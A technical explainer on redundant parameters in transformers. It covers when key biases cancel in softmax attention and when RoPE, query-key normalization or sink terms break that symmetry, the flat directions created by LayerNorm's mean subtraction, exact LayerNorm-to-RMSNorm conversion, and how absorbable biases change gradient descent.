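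Adding a number to each score also preserves the symmetry. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, a method that drops position vectors and instead lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. With a fixed slope m for each head, the score for an earlier token j becomes

qᵢ · kⱼ − m(i − j)

The key bias still contributes qᵢ · b_K, which is the same for every j and cancels in the softmax. The position term is −m(i − j) = −mi + mj, and −mi cancels for the same reason, so adding only mj to each score would give the same attention weights.

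### Why rotary embeddings make the key bias matter

Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, break the symmetry. They divide the entries of each query and key into pairs and treat each pair as a point in the plane. The model rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. If Rᵢ is the matrix for the rotation at position i, the score is

(Rᵢqᵢ) · (Rⱼkⱼ) = qᵢᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ kⱼ

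because undoing the rotation for position i and applying the one for position j leaves a rotation by the difference. The model adds the key bias before rotating, so the bias contributes qᵢᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ b_K. This depends on j and generally doesn't cancel.

For example, suppose a head has a single pair of entries that rotates by one radian per position, a query of (2, 0) and a key bias of (1, 0). Suppose also that W_K xⱼ is zero for every token, so each key consists only of the bias. Without rotation, three tokens would receive equal weights. With rotation, the scores at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 2cos(0), 2cos(1) and 2cos(2), or about 2, 1.08 and −0.83. The attention weights are about 0.686, 0.274 and 0.040, so the bias alone makes this head favour nearby tokens. A key bias need not have this effect in general. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that two identical keys at different distances can receive different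 scores under RoPE, and that which scores higher depends on the lengths and angles of the query and key pairs.

Morrow's statement that key biases are irrelevant in any softmax-based head therefore needs an exception for RoPE. RoPE also shrinks the multiplicative symmetry between W_Q and W_K, because S must commute with all the rotations. Morrow and Tran et al. both find that this leaves d redundant dimensions per head instead of d².

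Some models rotate only part of each query and key. The key bias still cancels in the unrotated entries, because its contribution to the score there doesn't depend on j. Phi-1, a small language model from Microsoft, has query and key biases and rotates 32 of the 64 entries in each head. Across its 768 heads, 768 × 32 = 24,576 key-bias parameters have no effect, more than in GPT-2 small.

### Constant parts of keys and attention sinks

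The fourth term of the expansion becomes b_Qᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ b_K under RoPE. It depends only on the distance between the tokens, so the two biases together can learn a preference for certain distances. 苏剑林 (2023), in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, predicted that this term would favour nearby tokens and help a model handle texts longer than those it was trained on. (苏剑林, or Su Jianlin, is the lead author of the paper that introduced RoPE.) The test compared two language models trained on sequences of 512 tokens, one with query and key biases and one without. Their accuracy at predicting tokens was as follows:

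| Test length | Without biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 52.37% | 52.75% |
| 1,024 | 33.15% | 50.99% |
| 2,048 | 22.85% | 45.25% |
| 4,096 | 17.87% | 39.55% |

In a layer that 苏剑林 plotted, the fourth term was the largest and declined with distance, as predicted. But according to a later note on the post, repeated tests gave somewhat unstable results, possibly because of differences in architecture and training settings. The comparison also switched both biases on together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the key bias.

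Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, studied constant parts of queries and keys more generally by averaging each over all positions. At distance p, a rotated pair contributes approximately

|q̄| |k̄| cos(φ + θp)

to the score, where q̄ and k̄ are the average query and key pairs, φ is the initial angle between them and θ is the speed of rotation. The largest average pairs were mostly ones that turn too slowly to complete a full circle within the model's context length. In one head of Phi-1, such a pair lowered the score by about 35 at distance zero, before the division by the square root of the head's width. Removing the pair's contribution raised the scores at distances up to about 50 almost equally, which the softmax would ignore. At longer distances the effect varied, and removing the pair would have let the head attend to distant tokens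 that it otherwise neglected. Slow rotation therefore preserves the symmetry approximately over short distances.

The same pair helped create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention from many positions regardless of their relevance. It lowered the attention scores of all but two of more than 800 tokens. The exceptions were an end-of-text marker and the first line break, whose keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the average query. Lowering every score equally would have had no effect, but these two tokens' scores were not lowered, so they received much of the attention. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have no query or key biases, yet Jonasson found similar slow pairs with large averages in both, so key biases are not necessary for this pattern. The constant directions that Menary and colleagues describe are one possible substitute.

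### Released models with and without key biases

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and BEiT, an image model from Microsoft, have query and value biases but no key bias. Instead of using RoPE, Whisper adds position vectors to its inputs and BEiT adds learned position terms to its scores, so a key bias would not change their attention weights.

Alibaba's Qwen models use RoPE, and the early ones kept the key bias. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), citing 苏剑林, says the developers removed biases from most layers but added them to the queries, keys and values to improve performance on longer texts. Qwen2 kept these biases, and according to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), they are the only biases in the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3 dropped them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) quotes the developers as saying they removed the biases and introduced query-key normalization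 to make training stable.

The key bias in Qwen2.5 is large enough to cause problems when keys are compressed. Language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and compressing these vectors saves memory. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) found that the bias accounted for most of the length of Qwen2.5's keys, which left few of the compressed format's levels to represent the differences between tokens. The paper proposes subtracting the bias before compression and adding it back afterwards. Without RoPE, the bias would not need to be added back, because leaving it out would not change the softmax output.

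### Normalizing keys after adding the bias

The normalization in Qwen3 would also have broken the symmetry if the key bias had stayed. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) rescales queries and keys so that their dot product becomes the cosine of the angle between them. For a normalized query q̂ᵢ, the key bias then contributes

q̂ᵢ · b_K / |W_K xⱼ + b_K|

If each key is divided by its norm after the bias b_K is added, the bias can change the attention weights. It adds q·b_K / ‖W_K xⱼ + b_K‖ to the score between a query q and key j. The numerator is the same for every j, but the denominator generally is not, so the softmax does not cancel this term. The bias also changes the denominator under the score's other term, q·W_K xⱼ.

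Suppose the query points along (1, 0), the keys before the bias are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each score is twice the cosine between the query and the key. The scores are 2 and 0, which give attention weights of about 0.881 and 0.119. A key bias of (3, 0) changes the keys to (4, 0) and (3, 1). Their cosines with the query are 1 and about 0.949, so the scores are 2 and about 1.897 and the weights are about 0.526 and 0.474. A large key bias makes all the keys point in similar directions, which flattens the attention pattern.

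Whether a key offset cancels depends on whether it is added before or after normalization. Some normalization layers add a learned offset after rescaling, and in a model without RoPE that offset would cancel just as an ordinary key bias does. *ViT-5* (2026), a paper on an image model, removes the query, key and value biases when it introduces query-key normalization, and reports a noticeable improvement. Because all three biases were removed together, the result doesn't show how much the key bias mattered.

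### Sigmoid attention and extra terms in the denominator

Changing the softmax can also break the symmetry. Sigmoid attention gives token j the weight σ(sᵢⱼ) without dividing by a common sum. When the key bias adds a positive number to the scores, every weight rises, as with the independent sigmoid outputs described earlier, so the key bias controls the head's total attention weight.

A softmax with an extra term in its denominator behaves similarly. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, each head learns a number a, and the attention weights are

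exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(a) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

The weights sum to less than 1, so a head can contribute little when no token is relevant. Adding c to every score has the same effect as replacing a with a − c. It preserves the ratios between the tokens' weights but changes their sum. For scores of (2, 1, 0) and a = 0, the weights sum to about 0.917. Lowering all the scores by 3 reduces the sum to about 0.356. The shift from a key bias is qᵢ · b_K, so the bias can turn the head up for some queries and down for others. A single number a generally can't compensate for this, because it is the same for every query. Fixing a at zero, which adds 1 to the denominator, breaks the symmetry in the same way. (The gpt-oss models also use RoPE, so their key biases would matter even without the extra term.)

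*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tests a related design in which each head learns an extra key k* with a value of zero. The extra key absorbed the attention that would otherwise go to the first token, and performance was comparable to that of a standard model. The paper calls these extra keys "key biases", but they are additional items to attend to, not vectors added to the existing keys. An extra key puts exp(qᵢ · k*) in the denominator, where gpt-oss has exp(a). Without RoPE or normalization, adding the same vector u to b_K and k* shifts every score, including the extra one, by qᵢ · u, and the softmax removes the shift. Because of this translation symmetry, the head still has as many flat directions as its keys have entries, although changing b_K alone affects the output.

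## The direction that LayerNorm removes

LayerNorm creates flat directions in the middle of a network, much as the softmax does at the output. Adding a constant to every entry of LayerNorm's input doesn't change its output, so a weight change that only adds such a constant has no effect. The weights applied to LayerNorm's output have a related redundancy, because that output never varies along one direction.

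### LayerNorm in three steps

For an input vector x with d entries, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, rescales the result to length √d, and then applies the learned gains γ and biases β:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ n + β, where n = √d Px / |Px| and P = I − (1/d)**11**ᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the matrix P subtracts the mean. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) describe this subtraction as a projection in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. P removes the part of x that lies along the all-ones vector **1** and keeps the part at right angles to it. LayerNorm then divides Px by the standard deviation, |Px|/√d. Because P**1** = 0, the inputs x and x + c**1** give the same output for any number c.

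For example, (4, 1, 1) has a mean of 2. Subtracting the mean gives (2, −1, −1), and rescaling to length √3 gives about (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). The input (104, 101, 101) gives the same result. RMSNorm skips the subtraction, so it turns (4, 1, 1) into about (1.63, 0.41, 0.41) and (104, 101, 101) into about (1.02, 0.99, 0.99).

Before the third step, the vector n always lies on a sphere inside the hyperplane of vectors that sum to zero. When d = 3, this sphere is a circle. The gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the biases move it. According to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026), the axes of this ellipsoid need not line up with the coordinate axes. Real implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes n slightly shorter than √d. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, therefore places the outputs inside the ellipsoid,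 with typical ones near its surface. The small constant doesn't affect the symmetry, because shifting the input doesn't change the variance.

### Flat directions in the writing weights

An attention or MLP layer ends by computing Wu + b and adding the result to the residual stream. Here u is a vector of m numbers computed inside the layer, so the writing matrix W has d rows and m columns. Add c₁ times the all-ones vector to the first column of W, c₂ times it to the second column and so on, and add a number s to every entry of b. The result is

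(W + **1**cᵀ)u + b + s**1** = Wu + b + (c · u + s)**1**

The stream therefore shifts along **1** by an amount that can differ from token to token. The shift remains in the stream as later layers add their outputs, but each of these layers reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which removes the shift. The final LayerNorm also removes it before the unembedding. Because the shift never affects the network's output, each writing layer has m + 1 flat directions. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point by showing that c and s can be random.

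These directions have the same form as the output layer's, so each column of the gradient for a writing matrix also sums to zero.

In GPT-2 small, the attention output matrix has 768 columns and the MLP output matrix has 3,072. Each column and each of the two bias vectors adds one flat direction, for a total of 769 + 3,073 = 3,842 per layer. The 12 layers have 46,104 flat directions, about five times the number of redundant key-bias parameters and about one for every 2,700 parameters in the model.

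Embeddings are also added to the residual stream. Each of GPT-2's 1,024 position vectors can move along **1** without changing the output, which adds 1,024 flat directions. The token embeddings would add one per token, but GPT-2 also uses them as its unembedding. Adding *c***1** to one token's embedding changes that token's logit by *c* times the sum of the final hidden state's entries. This sum varies between predictions, so weight tying breaks the symmetry.

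### When every reader normalizes first

The argument requires a mean-subtracting layer between each layer that writes to the residual stream and every layer that reads its output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three placements of normalization. Pre-LN, the common choice that GPT-2 uses, normalizes the input to each attention or MLP layer. Post-LN, used in early transformers, normalizes the stream after each addition, so it removes a writing layer's shift immediately. Peri-LN normalizes both the input and the output of each layer. All three preserve the flat directions in the writing matrices if they use LayerNorm. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use Peri-LN with RMSNorm, so they lack this symmetry.

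Dropout breaks the symmetry during training when it acts on a layer's output. It sets random entries to zero, which might turn a shift of (2, 2, 2, 2) into a multiple of (2, 0, 2, 2). This vector doesn't lie along **1**, so the next LayerNorm can't remove it entirely. Stochastic depth, a training method that randomly skips whole layers, preserves the symmetry because it keeps or drops all entries together. The symmetry is exact again at inference, when dropout is off.

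### Comparison with batch normalization

*Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the method, lists this invariance as "weight matrix re-centering". In the simplest case, LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer, and adding the same vector to every row of the layer's weight matrix does not change LayerNorm's output. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) shows the equivalent result that LayerNorm's mean subtraction effectively subtracts the average row from every row of the matrix.

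The original paper compared LayerNorm with other methods, including batch normalization, which computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each neuron across a batch of examples. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, has its own version of the comparison. For a linear layer without biases, the following changes do or don't preserve the normalized values:

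| Change | BatchNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the whole weight matrix by a positive number | Preserves | Preserves | Preserves |
| Add the same vector to every row of the weight matrix | Changes | Preserves | Changes |
| Multiply one neuron's weights by a positive number | Preserves | Changes | Changes |
| Multiply every input in the dataset by the same positive number | Preserves | Preserves | Preserves |
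| Add the same vector to every input in the dataset | Preserves | Changes | Changes |
| Multiply a single input by a positive number | Changes | Preserves | Preserves |

Only the second row describes a translation of weights. Batch normalization does create translation symmetries if the linear layer has biases, because subtracting a neuron's average over the batch removes that neuron's bias. Each bias can then move by itself. With LayerNorm, the biases can only move together, but every column of weights can move too. For a layer the size of GPT-2 small's MLP output, batch normalization would create 768 flat directions and LayerNorm creates 3,073. (At inference, batch normalization subtracts a stored average, so changing a bias does affect the output unless the stored average changes with it.)

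Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that LayerNorm's learned bias β cannot restore all the means that LayerNorm subtracts, because β is fixed and the mean differs from vector to vector. Batch normalization subtracts the same mean from a neuron's value on every example, so a learned bias can add it back.

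### Flat directions in the reading weights

Let z = γ ⊙ n + β be LayerNorm's output. The entries of n sum to zero, and nᵢ = (zᵢ − βᵢ)/γᵢ if no gain is zero. Summing over the entries gives

Σᵢ zᵢ/γᵢ = Σᵢ βᵢ/γᵢ

The right-hand side, written k below, doesn't depend on the input. So z has the same dot product with the vector 1/γ, whose entries are 1/γᵢ, for every token. For example, with γ = (1, 2, 4) and β = (0.5, 0, 0), the input (4, 1, 1) gives z ≈ (1.91, −1.41, −2.83), whose dot product with 1/γ = (1, 0.5, 0.25) is 0.5. The input (1, 4, 1) gives z ≈ (−0.21, 2.83, −2.83), and the dot product is again 0.5.

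A reading layer with matrix A computes Az plus a bias. Adding a(1/γ)ᵀ to A, where a has one entry per output, adds the constant vector ka to the result, and subtracting ka from the bias cancels this change exactly. A reading layer with m outputs and a bias therefore has m such flat directions. In GPT-2 small, the query, key and value matrices have 2,304 outputs per layer and the first MLP matrix has 3,072, so the 12 layers have 12 × 5,376 = 64,512 of these directions in total.

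In a model without rotary embeddings or key normalization, a key matrix doesn't need the compensating bias, because the change has the same effect as a key bias. When k is not zero, 1/γ is one of the constant directions described earlier.

Without output biases, fewer changes to the unembedding matrix leave the probabilities unchanged. Adding a(1/γ)ᵀ to the matrix adds ka to the logits, which changes the probabilities unless k is zero or all the entries of a are equal. If the entries are equal, every logit shifts by the same amount, and the softmax removes the shift.

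Strictly, the reading-side directions are translation symmetries only if γ and β are fixed, because the definition requires the same direction v at every setting of the parameters. If training can change γ and β, the loss is still constant along each straight line, but the line's direction depends on γ and β. The curvature along each line is therefore zero, but the Hessian times the line's direction can be nonzero away from critical points, because that direction changes with γ and β. Multiplying the gains into the reading matrix and absorbing β into the next layer's bias removes this complication, since every reading-side direction then has the form a**1**ᵀ, whatever the gains were.

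*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) expresses the same redundancy in Bayesian terms. The local learning coefficient measures a model's effective complexity, and each parameter in an ordinary model without redundancies contributes 1/2 to it. The paper proves that LayerNorm's mean subtraction lowers the coefficient of a following matrix with m outputs by exactly m/2, as much as removing m parameters would. RMSNorm does not lower it. The theorem requires the data to lie on a hyperplane through the origin. A nonzero k moves the hyperplane away from the origin, and a matrix without a bias then generally loses the redundancy.

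### Finding the 1/γ direction in trained models

In *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) looked for this direction in 14 language and vision models with 160 million to 35 billion parameters, nine using LayerNorm and five using RMSNorm. They ran text or images through each model and computed the covariance of the vectors leaving the final normalization layer. They then found the direction in which these vectors varied least and compared it with 1/γ.

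At random initialization, the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.9999 in all nine LayerNorm models and at most 0.10 in all five RMSNorm models. But gains usually start at 1, which makes 1/γ the all-ones vector, so this comparison detects mean subtraction but doesn't test the role of the gains.

The trained models provide the more demanding test. The direction of least variance still matched 1/γ in all nine, but in some it had moved far from the all-ones vector, as these five show:

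| Trained model | Cosine with 1/γ | Cosine with all-ones vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-1B (language) | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| DINOv2-base (vision) | 1.000 | 0.536 |
| DINOv3-ViT-L (vision) | 1.000 | 0.043 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision) | 1.000 | 0.007 |

A single small gain can rotate the direction without variation far from the all-ones vector. If γ = (1, 1, 1, 0.01), then 1/γ = (1, 1, 1, 100), which points almost entirely along the fourth axis. DINOv3-ViT-L has a gain of exactly zero, so the corresponding output entry always equals its bias and the direction without variation is that entry's axis. In Pythia-1B, the direction changed gradually across eight checkpoints from the start to the end of training. Its cosine with the all-ones vector fell from 1.000 to 0.991, while its cosine with 1/γ stayed at 0.998 or above.

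The match follows from algebra, so it mainly confirms that the implementations and measurements are accurate. It also doesn't depend on the data. Replacing photographs with synthetic noise in five vision models changed the cosine by less than one part in a million. The algebra also implies that when a fine-tuning method adds a small trainable matrix to a reading matrix, any part of the addition that lies along 1/γ can only act as a bias.

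Shirodkar and Narayanan also conclude that training opens other "dead" directions about 1,000 times deeper than 1/γ. At the input to the first attention layer of the trained Pythia-70M, they found a smallest eigenvalue of 0.00196, compared with 2.40 along 1/γ. But they averaged products of activations without first subtracting the average activation. The variance along 1/γ is exactly zero after training, so the 2.40 is the square of a constant that β contributes. The small eigenvalue shows that activations are small along some other direction, but they cannot vary less there than along 1/γ. The same issue affected the direction test in ViT-B/16, where the cosine with 1/γ was only 0.54 when the average was not subtracted.

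### Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm

The writing-side symmetry allows an exact conversion from LayerNorm to RMSNorm in a Pre-LN transformer. LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result on any vector whose mean is already zero, so it is enough to keep the mean of the residual stream at zero. Jiang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from each embedding vector.
2. Replace each writing matrix W with PW and its bias b with Pb.
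3. Replace every LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has the same gains and biases.

The second step subtracts each column's mean from that column, so (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). Every vector added to the stream then has a mean of zero, and so does their sum. The conversion moves the writing weights along flat directions until each column sums to zero, as centring does for logits. A model with weight tying needs separate embedding and unembedding matrices after the conversion, because the unembedding has to keep its original values.

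*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) uses the conversion to compress models. Rotating a vector and then applying RMSNorm without gains gives the same result as the opposite order, because rotation preserves length. LayerNorm lacks this property because it treats the all-ones direction differently from the others. After converting a model and multiplying the gains into the reading matrices, SliceGPT can rotate the stream so that its least important directions line up with individual coordinates, then delete those coordinates. The deletion is an approximation, unlike the conversion, which is exact. This method removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99% of their performance on a set of tasks.

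Jiang and colleagues also shorten the stream by one entry. When a vector's entries sum to zero, the last entry is minus the sum of the others, so the model need not store it. The reading-side symmetry lets them subtract the last column of each reading matrix from every column. This makes the last column zero, so they can drop it. A LayerNorm transformer of width d is therefore equivalent to one of width d − 1 with a slightly modified RMSNorm. In GPT-2 small, mean subtraction leaves 767 usable dimensions out of 768.

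The equivalence is only approximate in floating-point arithmetic, because rounding can leave the stream with a small nonzero mean. Jiang and colleagues converted ViT-H/14, a large pretrained vision model, to RMSNorm without changing its ImageNet accuracy. RMSNorm requires less computation, which reduced inference time by 3% on average for vision models and by up to 10% for small versions of GPT-3. The possible gain is smaller for GPT-3 versions with more than a billion parameters, where normalization takes less than 1% of inference time.

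Post-LN transformers need an extra step because the LayerNorm outputs in their residual stream generally have a nonzero mean after the gains and biases are applied. The model would have to recentre them explicitly before each RMSNorm, which loses some of the saving. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives a test for networks of any layout, which traces a LayerNorm's input back to all of its sources. The mean subtraction can move into earlier weights if every source either is a linear layer, whose columns can be centred, or already has a mean of zero.

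### Whether mean subtraction matters

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm succeeds because it rescales its input and that subtracting the mean is unnecessary. Brody and colleagues argue that the subtraction helps attention. If a task requires averaging over all tokens, a head needs to give them equal scores. Mean subtraction puts all the inputs to the keys at right angles to **1**, so a query along **1** gives every token a score of zero. (This account leaves out γ and β and combines the query and key matrices into one. With gains and biases, the query would point along 1/γ, and the scores would be equal but not necessarily zero.)

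They tested this with a one-layer transformer of width 8 that had to find the most common token in a sequence. Over ten random seeds, the models with mean subtraction learned queries close to the all-ones direction. Models without it also solved the task but needed three times as many training steps.

This result concerns how easily a model learns, because the conversion above shows that mean subtraction does not let Pre-LN transformers compute any extra functions. An RMSNorm transformer of the same width can learn centred writing weights and compute whatever the LayerNorm model computes. It can also give every token the same attention score by making the query zero. Brody and colleagues acknowledge that a linear layer could perform the projection and that the benefit appears mainly in small models. They suggest that larger models learn other ways to average.

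Gupta and colleagues argue that mean subtraction is redundant. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector before normalization. The average angles were close to 90° in six of the seven models, so they conclude that LayerNorm has almost nothing to remove.

An average of 90° doesn't establish this. If half of the vectors were at 80° and half at 100°, the average would be 90°, but every vector would have a component along **1** equal to about 17% of its length. The spread of the angles is therefore important too. For random vectors with no preferred direction, the cosine with any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which corresponds to a spread of about 57.3°/√d around 90°. This gives the last column below:

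| Model | Normalization | Width | Measured angle | Spread for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 101.48° ± 3.20° | 1.43° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.63° ± 1.84° | 1.27° |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.88° ± 1.84° | 1.27° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 88.74° ± 1.68° | 0.90° |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 89.27° ± 1.58° | 0.90° |
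| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 89.47° ± 0.15° | 0.90° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 90.01° ± 0.15° | 0.90° |

GPT-2 XL is a clear exception. Its average angle differs from 90° by eight times the spread expected for random vectors, and the component along **1** is negative, with a magnitude of about 20% of the vector's length. In the other LayerNorm models, the spread of the angles is about 1.5 to 1.9 times that of random vectors. A typical deviation from 90° in Pythia-6.9B corresponds to a component of about 2.8% of the vector's length, compared with 1.6% for random vectors.

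The two Llama models instead have spreads about one-sixth of the random value. Gupta and colleagues attribute angles near 90° to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but random vectors in such a space would have a spread of 0.90°, not 0.15°. Training with RMSNorm may suppress the all-ones component. Alternatively, the comparison with random vectors may be too simple, because a few very large entries often dominate the residual stream and make its vectors resemble one another. Measuring the angles between the same hidden states and many random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

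Deleting the mean subtraction from a trained LayerNorm model without adjusting its weights could change its outputs substantially, even if the component along **1** is small. Adding a(1/γ)ᵀ to a reading matrix, with the matching change to the bias, has no effect while LayerNorm is in place. But if the normalized input had a component t**1**, the addition would change the matrix's output by t · d · a, or 4,096ta at the width of Pythia-6.9B. Training on the loss alone does not favour a small response to this component. Centring the writing weights before deleting the mean subtraction avoids the problem at any angle, including GPT-2 XL's 101.5°.

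Mean subtraction seems to do little to make language models easier to train at current sizes. The Llama models show that a good language model can do without it, but they differ from the LayerNorm models in many other ways, so experiments that directly replace LayerNorm are better evidence. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the original RMSNorm experiments, replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm gave comparable performance and cut running time by 7% to 64%. Brody and colleagues also found that the benefit of mean subtraction fades in larger models.

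## Biases and embeddings that another layer can absorb

When two constants affect a network only through their combination, changing one can cancel a change to the other. The basic example is a bias b₁ added to the input of a layer that has a weight matrix W and its own bias b₂:

W(x + b₁) + b₂ = Wx + (b₂ + Wb₁)

The output depends on the biases only through the combined bias b₂ + Wb₁. Adding any vector δ to b₁ and subtracting Wδ from b₂ therefore leaves the output unchanged. Choosing δ = −b₁ sets the first bias to zero and changes the second to b₂ + Wb₁.

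### Where constants can move

Each of these substitutions preserves the function that the network computes, for any vector δ:

| Constants | Substitution | Does the direction depend on weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias b just before batch normalization | b → b + δ | No |
| Value bias b_V and attention output bias b_O | b_V → b_V + δ, b_O → b_O − W_Oδ | Yes |
| LayerNorm's bias β and the next layer's bias c | β → β + δ, c → c − Aδ | Yes |
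| Token embeddings eₜ and learned position embeddings pᵢ | eₜ → eₜ + δ for every token, pᵢ → pᵢ − δ for every position | No |

Here W_O is the attention layer's output matrix and A is the matrix that reads LayerNorm's output.

Batch normalization cancels any bias added just before it. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the method, therefore drops this bias and relies on the learned offset β, which is added after the rescaling. If a trained model kept a bias b, one can delete it by subtracting b from the stored average μ. After training, one can also merge the normalization into the preceding layer by multiplying each neuron's weights by γ/σ and replacing its bias with β + γ(b − μ)/σ, where σ is the stored standard deviation and γ is the gain.

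The value bias passes through attention unchanged because the attention weights aᵢⱼ for each query sum to 1:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(W_V xⱼ + b_V) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼW_V xⱼ + b_V

The layer then multiplies each head's result by that head's block of W_O and adds b_O. With several heads, the combined bias is b_O plus the sum of W_O b_V over the heads. Morrow points out that training can determine only this total, not the separate biases. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documentation for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, describes a step that moves every value bias into b_O. According to the documentation, these constants make individual heads harder to interpret, although it makes no difference which head a constant belongs to.

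A bias that another layer can absorb may still have a large effect. When Namazifar and colleagues replaced RoBERTa-large's value biases with random numbers without changing the output biases, accuracy fell to 49.08% on SST-2, which has two classes, and to 31.82% on MNLI, which has three. Both results are close to chance and worse than those for random query biases. Subtracting the resulting shift from the output biases would have kept the original accuracy.

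When a matrix A multiplies LayerNorm's output, β adds a constant Aβ to the result, which the next bias can supply instead. If several matrices multiply the same output, each one's bias must be adjusted separately. In GPT-2, adding δ to the β before an attention layer requires subtracting W_Qδ from the query bias and W_Vδ from the value bias. The key bias needs no adjustment because it cancels in the softmax. Other biases can absorb all 9,216 value-bias entries in GPT-2 small and all 18,432 entries of β in the LayerNorms before its attention and MLP layers.

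Token and position embeddings are simpler because the model adds them directly. If δ is added to every token embedding and subtracted from every position embedding, it cancels before any weights act on it. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions. BERT adds a third learned vector that marks which segment of the input a token belongs to, so it has two independent sets of these directions.

Some models also let a constant move between attention and MLP biases. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, describe an image model, ViT-22B, that gives both components the same input and adds their results to the stream together:

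y = x + MLP(x′) + Attention(x′), where x′ is the normalized x

If attention and the MLP run in parallel and both have output biases, only the sum of the two biases matters. In the usual sequential layout, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, so moving a constant from one bias to the other changes the MLP's input, unless the constant lies along the all-ones vector and LayerNorm removes it.

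### When absorption fails

A nonlinear function between two biases generally prevents the second from absorbing the first. For inputs of −1 and 1, ReLU(x) gives 0 and 1, while ReLU(x + 1) gives 0 and 2. The bias of 1 adds nothing to the first output and 1 to the second, so no constant added afterwards can replace it. The first bias in an MLP is therefore not redundant, and batch normalization's β isn't either when a ReLU follows it. *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) shows that the gain γ can pass through the nonlinearity into the next layer's weights, but the offset remains as β/γ. For a ReLU, this requires γ to be positive. In the paper's experiments, learning γ and β had very little effect on performance, so a parameter that no other layer can absorb isn't necessarily important.

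Dividing by the standard deviation in LayerNorm is also nonlinear. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that biases in transformers with only attention layers mostly amount to biases on the logits. They leave out layer normalization. With layer normalization, a constant in the residual stream is divided by a number that varies by position before it reaches the logits, so a fixed output bias can't replace that constant.

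The output bias b_O can't absorb the value bias if the attention weights don't sum to 1. In the earlier gpt-oss example, a head's total weight was 0.917 for one set of scores and 0.356 for another. A value bias of 1 would contribute those amounts, and a constant b_O cannot match both. Dropout on the attention weights has a similar effect during training, because it makes their sum vary randomly.

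Absorption can also fail because the receiving layer has no bias, as with the query, key and value layers of GPT-Neo, an open language model. To remove β from such a model, TransformerLens gives those layers biases of zero, then adds β's contributions to them.

Elhage and colleagues note that a model can do without biases if one entry of its activations is always 1, because the weights on that entry then act as a bias. LayerNorm's output has a similar constant component, since its dot product with 1/γ is always the same number k. Let k′ be the value of k after δ is added to LayerNorm's bias β. If k′ is not zero, subtracting (Aδ/k′)(1/γ)ᵀ from the next layer's weight matrix A cancels the change. This method can alter β but cannot eliminate it, because setting β to zero makes k′ zero.

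### How a redundant bias changes training

For the value bias and for β, the direction (δ, −Wδ) changes whenever training changes W, so shifting along it is not strictly a translation symmetry. The same is true of LayerNorm's reading-side directions. At fixed W, the loss is constant along each line in the direction (δ, −Wδ), but its gradient varies.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on one example, ḡ its average over examples, and M the average of gxᵀ. The chain rule gives

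∂L/∂b₂ = ḡ, ∂L/∂b₁ = Wᵀḡ and ∂L/∂W = M + ḡb₁ᵀ

Moving δ into b₁, with the matching change to b₂, adds ḡδᵀ to the gradient for W. This term is zero only when ḡ is zero, meaning that no small change to b₂ would reduce the loss.

For example, let the layer compute w(x + b₁) + b₂ with w = 1, and let the loss be half the squared error on a single example with input 1 and target 2. The biases (b₁, b₂) = (0, 3) and (3, 0) both give the function x + 3, which predicts 4. But the gradient for w is 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.05 gives these results:

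| Starting biases | New function | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.9x + 2.81 | 3.71 |
| (3, 0) | 0.6x + 1.64 | 2.24 |
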